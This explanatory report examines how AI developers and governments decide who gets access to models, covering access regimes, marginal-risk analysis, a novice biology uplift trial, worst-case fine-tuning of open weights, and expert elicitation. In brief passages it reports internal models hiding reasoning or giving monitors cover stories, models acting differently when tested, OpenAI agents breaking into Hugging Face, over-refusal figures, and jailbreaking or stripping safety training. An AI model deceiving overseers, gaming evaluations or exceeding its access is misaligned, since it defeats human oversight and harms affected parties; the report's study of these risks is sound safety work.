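# Deciding who gets access to an AI model when evidence is uncertain and harms are uneven

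## What an access decision is and why it is hard

An artificial intelligence (AI) model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with the code that runs them. The company that trains a model must decide who may use it. The company can keep the model for its own staff, let a few outside organisations use it, sell access to the public over the internet, or publish the weights for anyone to download. An access decision is a choice about which groups may use which parts of a model, how, and from when. Developers make most of these decisions, and governments have begun to delay or overrule them. Both usually have to decide before anyone knows how much harm or good the model will do.

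Companies make very different access decisions, even at the same time. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, in one week of November 2026 OpenAI limited its most capable security model to approved customers, Meta began selling a cheap model for repetitive tasks, and the Chinese company Baidu published the weights of a new model.

### Aspects, styles and groups

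*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) breaks access into three elements. Model aspects are the things a developer could share, such as weights, code, training data or sample outputs. Access styles are what the recipient may do with an aspect, such as sampling its outputs, inspecting it, fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples) or modifying it outright. Access groups are the recipients, such as the company's own staff, government institutes, auditors, researchers and the general public. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) calls the whole set of permissions an access regime. In its example, a company gives the model's weights to a government AI safety institute, lets trusted researchers fine-tune the model through an API (an interface that lets one program call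 another) and offers everyone else a chat window.

The words "open" and "closed" leave out most of these distinctions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable, the general product, has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology, while only vetted security teams and life scientists may use Mythos. The aspect is the same, but the style and the group differ. OpenAI instead varies the aspect, giving outside assessors access to parts of its models that no customer sees. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements under which four evaluation organisations receive saved copies of models, source code and training data when an evaluation calls for them.

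The elements are not fully separate. Kembery and colleagues point out that a user with access to one can sometimes extract information about another. They are also wary of picturing access as a line from closed to open, because this suggests that each step adds a similar amount of use and danger, which nobody has shown.

A decision-maker also has to ask who can actually use the access a regime permits. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large model whose weights Meta had published, took at least eight high-end graphics processors, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers. Anyone could download the model but few could run it, while people could use a closed model through a free chat window with only a browser. The barrier is lower for small models, some of which run on a personal computer.

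### From internal use to open weights

The options differ in what the developer can see and take back after granting access. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) distinguishes seven levels of access. Four are enough for most decisions, though one case falls between levels.

Limiting a model to internal use is still an access decision, because the company's staff and automated systems use the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates research in sealed computing environments, practical work by employees, and use by outsiders, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. A developer can monitor nearly all internal use, and OpenAI says it now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. It tightened its controls after July 2026, when its own agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI could shut the agents down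 but could not undo the break-in. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

At the next, wider level of access, selected partners use a model hosted on the provider's servers, where the provider can monitor its use and withdraw it. The provider knows who each partner is and roughly what they want the model for. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI by default accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber, its model for finding and exploiting software flaws, only from approved networks. Anthropic by default requires data from Mythos models to be kept for 30 days for safety monitoring. It temporarily exempts some security customers who already had a zero-retention arrangement, so even vetted access can leave gaps in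 the record. The number of partners varies a good deal. Anthropic began Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, with roughly 50 partners and then added about 150, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

A provider can quickly withdraw access to a model it hosts. In June 2026 Anthropic took two models offline, days after unveiling them, to comply with a US directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later it restored one of them to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). But a provider cannot take back what users have already obtained from a model, such as a list of flaws or a working attack program.

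Public hosted access opens the model to many more people, but the provider can still cut them off. Solaiman and colleagues describe how the provider can require users to identify themselves, limit the rate of their requests and block them at any time. However, some users will jailbreak the model (use prompts to get past its safeguards), others may steal someone else's access key, and honest customers have reason to object to a provider reading their sensitive data. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to capability, would limit access to the most capable systems to hosted interfaces or formal access agreements. It would require identity checks, logging and revocation so that every use can be traced to an accountable party, and it would set a capability ceiling above which nobody should build or deploy a system.

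Gated downloads are the awkward case. The developer vets applicants and then gives them the model's files. Meta released LLaMA to approved researchers this way in February 2023, and according to Brammer, the weights were circulating online a week after Meta began taking requests. A prudent decision-maker would assume that files released through a gated download will probably become public.

Open weights are parameters that anyone can download and that the developer cannot recall. Users benefit greatly because they can keep sensitive data private, stay on the same version, and adapt the model. But the developer can see almost nothing of how the model is used, and others can remove its safeguards. Brammer cites researchers who removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. A mistaken release is also hard to contain, because the files can cross any border and stay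 in use indefinitely.

A developer can therefore publish the weights of a hosted model later, but cannot restrict access again once the weights are public. For this reason, an interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested opening a system in stages, with papers first, then an API, and the weights last, once people understand the system's safety better.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

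People use "risk" for every kind of not knowing, and access decisions contain at least three kinds, which call for different treatment.

Risk, in the narrow sense, means that the decision-maker can list the possible outcomes and has sound probabilities for them. The evidence on how often GPT-6 Cyber goes out of bounds comes close to this standard. IBTimes Australia reports that, without its deployment safety instructions, the model did so in 0.07% of graded test runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. Over 10,000 similar runs, that would mean about 7 incidents instead of 551, a number a provider can plan for. But the rate may not hold for work unlike the tests, and few outsiders have yet checked OpenAI's results.

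Under uncertainty, the decision-maker can describe what might happen but has no good basis for saying how likely it is. The standard example is capability overhang, in which a model has abilities that its developers did not foresee and that users later bring out with new prompts or further training. A developer about to publish a model's weights knows this has happened with earlier models but cannot use that history to estimate how likely it is with the new one. Brammer calls the implications highly speculative because nobody can assess a hidden ability without knowing what it is.

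Deep uncertainty means that the parties cannot agree on the probabilities, on how to model the situation or on the values at stake. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic about their unreleased models. Some insiders believed that researchers would find a way to control the most advanced systems. Others doubted this and wanted the companies to stop training new models. More testing may not settle the disagreement because, according to the same sources, some internal models hide their reasoning or produce a cover story for the people monitoring them. A clean result would therefore reassure the first group but prove little to the second. The sources are anonymous, and OpenAI replied that it has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, so the article is better evidence that the disagreement exists than of who is right.

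One decision can involve all three kinds. A team may know its model's error rate on routine tasks, only be able to guess what outsiders will do with the weights, and disagree about whether anyone can control the model's successor. A single percentage for "the risk of release" would hide those differences.

### Two ways to be wrong

Over-release means giving access that does net harm, and over-restriction means refusing access that would do net good. A release can hurt some people and still be right if it does more good than harm. Both are measured against what would have happened if the developer had refused access, so the relevant risk is the marginal risk, which is the risk the decision adds. If attackers already have a substitute, another tool that gives them about the same capability, refusing access prevents little harm.

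Kembery and colleagues describe the harms of both incautious access and too much caution. Incautious access can make a model easier to jailbreak or enhance, spread unsecured copies around the world, and leave officials knowing less about who is using which models. Too much caution leaves valuable uses undeveloped and concentrates power over the technology in a few hands. It can also delay safety research, which needs close access to models. In their most concrete example, speakers of languages with little written material online may depend on somebody fine-tuning a model for them, so a blanket ban on fine-tuning would harm them much more than English speakers.

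Over-restriction also happens on a small scale, many times a day, whenever a safeguard refuses a legitimate request. Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2 triggers about 55% fewer such refusals than the previous version, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a blog roundup of vendors' own figures. Without the number of refusals in the previous version, the percentage does not show how many honest users are still refused.

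Granting too much access is easier to detect than granting too little. It produces victims, incident reports and sometimes lawsuits, whereas nobody files a report about a software flaw that a defender missed because they were refused access. Someone who learns only from complaints will therefore tend to become too cautious, unless pressure to make sales pushes them the other way. A decision-maker can also make both errors at once, by giving the public more access than is safe and a hospital's security team less than it needs.

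### Three asymmetries

Most arguments for caution rest on at least one of three claims about how the two errors differ. These claims are easy to confuse because all three may be true in the most debated case, openly releasing the weights of a dangerous model.

The first is about size, since one error may cause a far larger loss than the other. In an invented example, a model finds software flaws. Withholding it causes society a loss of 100 units if it is harmless, and releasing it causes a loss of 900 over a year if it is dangerous. Let *p* be the probability that it is dangerous. Someone who wants only to minimize expected loss should release it when 900*p* is less than 100(1 − *p*), or when *p* is below 10%. If the two errors caused equal losses, the threshold would be 50%.

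Irreversibility concerns what the developer can do after learning that it was wrong. Suppose the harm builds up evenly over the year. With open weights, the full loss of 900 occurs. With hosted access, a provider that notices the harm and withdraws the model after one month limits the loss to 75, which raises the threshold from 10% to about 57% even though the model and the evidence are the same. This assumes that the provider does notice and that the harm stops when access stops, which would not be true of a stolen database or a published exploit. Refusing access can also be irreversible. Kembery and colleagues suggest that the years in which models are still fairly safe may be a critical period for safety research, and research time lost to a refusal in those years cannot be recovered.

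The third asymmetry is between who benefits and who is harmed. Suppose the 100 units of benefit go to software firms that subscribe to the model, and the 900 units of harm fall on patients of hospitals that never used it. The 10% threshold stays the same because it depends only on the totals. The patients might still refuse the gamble at 5%, or even 1%, and could reasonably complain that nobody asked them. Changing the terms of access can reduce this imbalance. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential-service providers with limited resources, according to IBTimes Australia, which would help some of the organisations most exposed to attack defend themselves.

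Each asymmetry can occur without the others. A leak of one customer's records is irreversible but may be minor. A month's delay to a security tool is easy to end, but the burden may fall entirely on people with no say in it. Each asymmetry also calls for a different remedy, so saying only that "the stakes are asymmetric" does not justify any of them. A large possible loss calls for a stricter threshold, an irreversible step calls for delay or a form of access that the provider can withdraw, and an uneven burden calls for consultation, compensation or a different choice of groups.

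### What the 2024 paper left open

Kembery and colleagues listed, among other open problems, how to govern access when uncertainty is high or when risks affect groups unequally. They also listed how to structure decisions so that they withstand perverse incentives, such as a company's duty to its shareholders or the pressure of a race. They thought good decisions were unlikely by default, because experts lacked data on the effects of different styles of access, and companies might lack the incentive to act on such data if they had it.

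The pressure has not eased since. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days of November 2026, and employees told Mills they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety. But OpenAI says it has paused internal training and held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

A decision-maker can still work through the problem in a sensible order. The first step is to gather evidence on what the model adds to what people can already do. Where that evidence is insufficient, experts can estimate probabilities and state how uncertain they are. The decision-maker can then identify the gains and harms to particular groups and ask those groups what they would accept. Only then is there enough information to choose a decision rule. After that, the decision-maker can plan access in stages, test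 the plan against what competitors may do, and settle who decides and when they must review the decision.

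## Judging the evidence on what a model adds to existing risk

An access decision depends on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what already exists. Researchers have much less evidence about this than about what models can do. A test may show that a model can explain how to grow a dangerous virus, but the explanation may already be in a textbook, and a reader who has it may still fail at the laboratory work. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, cites an MIT study as a cautionary tale. The researchers assessed the dangers of open models without comparing them with closed models or an ordinary web search, so their results could not show what the open models added.

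### The marginal-risk framework

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes six steps for assessing how much a model adds to existing risk. It applies them to two threats: the automated search for software flaws, and the use of AI to turn photographs of real people into sexual images without their consent.

The analyst first specifies the threat, including who would carry it out, with what resources and by what method. "Cybersecurity" is too broad a category, because finding software flaws and writing malware need separate analyses.

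The next step is to assess the risk that exists without the model. Attackers have long used fuzzers, programs that feed software odd inputs until something breaks. People altered images with Photoshop for years, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older techniques to produce over 100,000 sexualised images of women.

The analyst then lists existing defences. Software companies layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything, and many pay outsiders to report flaws. Victims of altered images have fewer defences and rely mainly on platforms agreeing to take the images down.

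The analyst asks what the model adds to existing risk only at the fourth step. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models to find software flaws. The evidence on images was clear. People could fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, and others with no skill could then use it. This had already harmed people in several real cases.

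The fifth step is to ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Defenders can run flaw-finding tools on their own systems before attackers do. Image models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can realistically stop them from spreading, although platforms can remove versions made for abuse. The last step is to state the assumptions and uncertainties behind the result.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk when used to find software flaws and considerable risk when used to make abusive images. The first conclusion is dated because it assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved, and OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face. The break-in does not refute the conclusion, since those agents were not running on public weights, but anyone relying on the conclusion today would have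 to repeat the analysis.

Six of seven earlier studies of misuse were incomplete when assessed against the framework. They did not provide enough evidence to show an increase in risk, though this does not make their findings wrong. The framework's designers acknowledge that it does not weigh benefits against risks or consider what is lost by withholding a model, and that it cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of.

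The result also depends on the baseline, which is what the analyst compares the model with. Suppose 5% of novices can do some dangerous task with a web search, 9% with an open model that is already public, and 10% with the new model. The new model adds five percentage points over web search but only one over the existing open model. A developer choosing between open weights and hosted access needs to compare the open version with a hosted version of the same model. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the hosted version is safe, because users can jailbreak it.

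### Benchmarks, red-teaming and incidents

Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. They are easy to repeat and let an analyst compare a new model with its substitutes, but it is much harder to judge from a score how much harm a model could cause. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, yet OpenAI judged it to be below its "High" danger level. The expert baseline may itself be weak. Wei, Paskov and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that comparisons between models and people need more rigour and transparency. A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested, and frontier models are increasingly able to tell, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

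In red-teaming, people or programs attack a model to make it do something it should not. One success proves that the behaviour is possible, but a failure shows only that these testers could not produce it with the time and methods they had. The result also applies only to the version they attacked. Red-teaming a hosted model with its filters on gives some evidence about hosted access but almost none about open weights, since anyone who downloads the model can leave the filters out. Decision-makers therefore need results with and without safeguards, but *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* finds that companies rarely test both and often report results too vaguely to inform policy.

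Incidents are the only direct evidence of harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, a fact that no benchmark could have established. But incidents are recorded only after the harm, and counting them does not show how many would have happened without the model. Nobody monitors downloaded models centrally, so a lack of reports about them is weak evidence that people are not misusing them. The fact that a catastrophe has never happened is also very weak evidence that the risk is low.

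### A controlled trial with novices

A controlled trial of human uplift measures marginal risk more directly. Researchers give one group the model and another only the tools they would otherwise have, then compare what the two groups achieve. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory.

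The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. All participants first received four hours of training in using such models, then worked alone in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They were given goals but no instructions, so they had to find their own methods and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that would normally block dangerous requests.

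The five tasks imitated reverse genetics, in which a scientist builds a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers chose a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. A preliminary task was handling small volumes of liquid accurately, and the final task was measuring RNA. Hong and colleagues registered the trial in advance and made completion of all three core tasks the primary endpoint, the result by which they would judge the trial. The people assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them.

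Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (rate ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

The other results, however, generally favored the AI group, which had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the AI group's successes came about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing how few people finished, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. They had not planned this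 analysis, so it deserves less trust than the primary endpoint would have if more people had finished.

The models often gave participants good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they frequently gave wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, and a novice may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, which suggests that access alone is not enough for people to make full use of a model's capabilities.

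The trial found no significant difference, but AI may still have had an effect. A significance test measures how surprising the results would be if AI made no difference, and with only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a large effect. The interval on the primary endpoint runs from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI more than doubling it. The trial's planners had assumed much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and experts and practised forecasters in a companion survey predicted 12% and 27%. At the 6.6% rate that actually occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%.

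The trial is still useful because its pooled estimate makes a very large effect on novices' work at each task unlikely for the models of mid-2025, which benchmarks alone had not shown. But Hong and colleagues caution against reading the estimate as a worst case. The participants were novices, did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and did simplified tasks separately, not as one project. Someone deciding on a late-2026 model can start from a modest effect, but has to adjust it for better models, more practised users and software that links a model to laboratory equipment. The trial's funders, who advised on the design but had no authority over it, included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up.

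### What a negative result is worth

A decision-maker can work out how far a clean test should reassure them with Bayes' rule, which combines what they believed before the test with how often the test is right. Take an invented example. Before testing, the decision-maker thinks there is a 20% probability that a model gives dangerous uplift. The test detects such uplift 60% of the time and raises a false alarm on 10% of harmless models. Out of 1,000 models like this one, the results would be:

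| | Test positive | Test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous uplift | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| No dangerous uplift | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 800 models that pass, 80 are dangerous, so a negative result halves the probability that a model is dangerous, from 20% to 10%. A positive result raises the probability to 60%, which still leaves a 40% chance that the model is harmless.

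Whether 10% is low enough depends on how the developer plans to release the model. In the earlier example of a model that finds software flaws, the threshold for open weights was exactly 10%, so this negative result would leave the developer indifferent about releasing them. The threshold for hosted access was about 57%, so a negative result would clearly support hosted access and a positive result would narrowly count against it.

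A better test would change this estimate more than further argument about the prior. A single negative result would bring the 20% down to 1% only if the test detected about 96% of dangerous models. Running the same imperfect test twice would bring it down to about 5%, but only if the two results were independent. If the first run misses a danger because the testers don't know how to bring out the ability, or because the model hides it, the second run will probably miss it too.

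The same arithmetic works for the biology trial. Suppose someone thought there was a 20% chance that AI doubled a novice's odds of finishing the core tasks and an 80% chance that it had no effect. The trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling and the conventional 5% chance of a false alarm, so its negative result should lower that 20% only to about 14%. If they had instead given a 20% chance to a tripling of the odds, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting, the result should lower it to about 7%. The trial is therefore much better evidence against a large effect than against a moderate one.

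### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Open-weight models need a different kind of test because anyone can retrain them. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two gpt-oss models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company examined whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach the "High" level of danger in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. In biology, "High" means a model can give novices enough real help to create known biological threats.

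*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to answer these questions by acting as an attacker. They trained a private copy of the model to stop refusing harmful requests, then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They compared the altered copies with o3 and with three open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

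In biology, the altered copy scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and below it on the rest. In tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model. In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped, and every model failed the most realistic exercises unless it received hints. On most of the biology tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched the version OpenAI planned to release. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model did not reach "High", and the company released it.

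This is stronger evidence about open weights than red-teaming a finished product, because the researchers tested what the model could do after retraining. OpenAI did not retrain the rival open models, so it probably erred towards caution by understating what attackers could already do with them and overstating what gpt-oss added. But the tests might also have understated the danger, since Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their supporting software simple, and a determined attacker might get more out of the model. They also measured danger with benchmarks, so the doubts about what benchmark scores mean in a laboratory apply here too. The biology trial offers a partial check, since o3 was among the models its participants could use.

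OpenAI also asked outsiders to review the method. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly dealt with all six urgent ones. OpenAI said it had set its threshold for "High" in biology and chemistry beforehand but would not disclose the threshold or its reasons for it. This left a serious gap, because outsiders can check how the model scored but not whether the score should have stopped the release.

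The review was narrow. METR could suggest only steps that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, and OpenAI did not ask it whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The review also left out attackers with more resources than the imagined one, and honest biology companies that retrain the model and publish the result. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and removed one reference at OpenAI's request, though it says its conclusions did not change.

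### How little evidence there is

OpenAI's tests had gaps, but most open models come with far less testing. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research institute RAND, proposed four approaches to evaluation suited to open weights. It also examined how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. One family met the criteria for all four approaches, and most met none. The other 36 may still be safe, but for most of them nobody has published the kind of evidence that would settle the question. A small model with no dangerous abilities may not need all four approaches, and *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) argues that an evaluation should provide meaningful information about risk without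 an excessive burden.

The US government had faced the same shortage two years earlier. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, drew on public comments and existing research to assess open weights. NTIA concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. It recommended that the government collect evidence about what the models can do, compare it with thresholds of concern, and act if necessary. *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA's report, suggested watching leading closed models for early warning, because open models tend to match them within months or years. It also recommended that the government standardise audits and, where appropriate and lawful, require them.

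People on both sides can misuse this finding, which was that the government should keep examining the evidence on open weights and that advice is useful only if somebody follows it. The finding did not establish that open weights were safe or that they were too dangerous to allow.

The follow-up has been patchy. In the European Union, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models have had a legal duty to evaluate them since August 2025. The United States now has a voluntary safety review of AI models, but it apparently excludes models with open weights, according to MacCarthy (2026) in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Little about the programme is public, so its scope may differ. If he is right, the government is not using the programme to gather evidence on the models NTIA wanted it to monitor. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*,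 published in November 2026, still finds that most evaluations do not systematically compare a model with existing alternatives.

### When small increments add up

Many critics object to judging models by marginal risk, even when analysts measure it well. If every developer may add a little risk to what already exists, and each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, total risk can grow without limit even though no single release looks bad. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, call this a "boiling frog" effect. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends against comparing a new model with every other available model, since some of those already lack sufficient safeguards. Wallace and colleagues raise the same concern about their own method and say developers should also consider absolute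 risk.

Suppose a developer may release any model that raises the yearly risk of a serious attack by no more than 10% over its level at the time. Ten releases, each exactly at the limit, would comply with the rule but multiply the original risk by about 2.6. Tests might not detect the individual increases, because the margins of error in evaluations like OpenAI's can be several percentage points wide.

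The usual reply is to hold the baseline constant. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. It finds that developers often don't make clear which one they use. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) likewise separates standards fixed at a point in time from assessments of what a model adds. In the example, a rule capping total risk at twice its original level would allow seven releases and stop the eighth.

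A fixed baseline also has problems. An analyst has to keep estimating what attackers could do today if nobody had released a model since 2023. Changes in defences can make the old level of risk too strict or too lenient a standard. Total risk is also harder to measure than a difference between two models, because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances.

The eighth developer could also reasonably object to the cumulative limit, because its model adds no more risk than each of the seven before it, and withholding it would lower the total by only about 9%. But that doesn't make the total acceptable. Once the total is near the limit, measures have to cover more than one developer, for example through safeguards on all the hosted models or stronger defences against attack.

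A model that only matches an existing one can still add risk. Williams and colleagues point out that accidents, such as harmful advice to people in a mental health crisis, will probably increase with the number of users. Two models with different strengths may also be more dangerous together than either is alone. This matters because some companies' safety policies let them relax safeguards when a rival releases a similar model without those safeguards.

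Marginal risk is therefore still a useful measure, though the objection is right that it should not be the only standard. A decision-maker needs to compare the model with current substitutes to estimate what one access decision would change, and to compare risk with its level at a fixed date to see whether the accumulated risk is still tolerable. Each figure should appear with its baseline and the baseline's date, and the comparison should be repeated when a new substitute appears or users find a way to make the model more capable.

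## Turning expert judgement into probabilities

Tests measure what a model can do, but deciding who gets access also requires estimating how likely people are to be harmed. Someone has to judge how often a model that solves a certain hacking puzzle, or coaches a novice through a laboratory step, will lead to a successful attack. Expert elicitation is a family of procedures for turning such judgements into probabilities and recording the reasons for them. Nuclear regulators have long used it because there have been too few serious reactor accidents to estimate their frequency by counting.

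### An elicitation from start to finish

The organiser first needs a question whose answer can be checked later. Two experts could look back after a year and still disagree about whether a model was dangerous, so the question should specify an event, a size, a deadline and a judge. For example, if the developer publishes the weights, will the national cybersecurity agency link the model to an attack costing at least $100 million within twelve months? The experts answer the same question for hosted access, and the difference between their two answers is the estimated risk that open weights would add. Only one of the two forecasts can be checked, because the developer will choose only one option.

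Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, describe a small pilot of the remaining steps. They asked security experts how likely a cybercrime group was to create working malware with a language model's help. The experts had to assume that a particular puzzle from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, was the hardest the model could solve. The researchers repeated the question for five puzzles, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve.

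Everyone worked from the same evidence file, which described each puzzle and gave a 25% probability of success without a model. For a real access decision, the file would also need test results with and without safeguards, a list of substitutes, and recent trends in what models can do.

For each puzzle, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and write down an estimate with a short reason. Making the first estimate alone matters because people tend to move towards the first number they hear. Organisers should also ask for a range. In one common sequence, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best estimate, and then their confidence that the true value lies within the range. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a four-step sequence of this kind to reduce overconfidence.

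The experts then saw each other's answers, discussed them for five minutes and revised their own. On the easiest puzzle, one expert first said 75%, while two others in the same group said about 25%. After the discussion, the first expert lowered their estimate to 30%. Participants also asked how strong the victim's defences were, how long the attackers had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once, all of which the question should have specified. The later methodology settles the last point by defining "can solve" as succeeding more than nine times out of ten.

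Finally, the organisers pooled the revised estimates. The probability of success rose from 25% to 30–35% with the models of early 2025, and to 40–65% with a model that could solve Cybench's hardest puzzles. Only seven experts answered every question, and the organisers discarded answers from two people who had misread a question.

### Delphi, IDEA and performance weighting

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer separately, and a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of their estimates and arguments. The experts then revise their answers, usually over several rounds, until the answers stop changing much. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague. But the method is slow. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) report in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round study typically takes three to four months, longer than many developers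 wait between models.

The pilot used the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), a modified Delphi method. Experts talk to one another directly to clear up wording and share evidence, but they don't have to agree, because the organiser combines their final answers mathematically. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) found in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* that pooled judgements almost always beat individual ones, and that discussion and revision improved them further. These findings support pooling and discussion but don't show how IDEA compares with other protocols.

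Discussion can also pull a group towards a shared error. Murray and colleagues split their experts into two groups that had the same evidence. One group came to believe that a model able to solve hard puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other decided that real malware work is too messy for puzzle-solving to matter much. Lorenz and Fritz calculate that the two groups' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. The groups were small, so chance could explain part of the gap, but an organiser with only one group would not have seen the disagreement.

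Roger Cooke's classical model weights experts by how well they do on test questions. Before the real questions, each expert gives ranges for "seed" questions whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the true answer to 18 out of 20 questions is well calibrated, while one whose ranges contain only 8 is badly overconfident. Experts get more weight for good calibration and narrow ranges, and those who do very badly may get none.

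Performance weighting doesn't always change the answer. Lorenz and Fritz report that in a study of how melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, the performance-weighted median for 2050 under high warming was about the same as the equally weighted one. The method also depends on seed questions that resemble the real one, and for AI the best forecasters on one subject may be the worst on another. In a 2022 tournament, specialists gave higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) to the AI progress that later occurred. But superforecasters came closest to predicting the result of the trial of novices in a biology laboratory, and virologists were furthest off.

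A developer with a few weeks to decide could therefore reasonably use IDEA with equal weights and two separate groups of experts. Asking a few seed questions before the real one would still be worthwhile, mainly to show the experts how overconfident they are.

### Pooling three experts

Suppose three experts put the probability that a release causes severe harm at 1%, 5% and 30%. The arithmetic mean is 12%, and the median, or middle answer, is 5%. A third method uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The experts' odds are 1/99, 5/95 and 30/70. Multiplying these and taking the cube root gives a geometric mean of about 0.0611, which converts to a probability of 0.0611/1.0611, or 5.8%.

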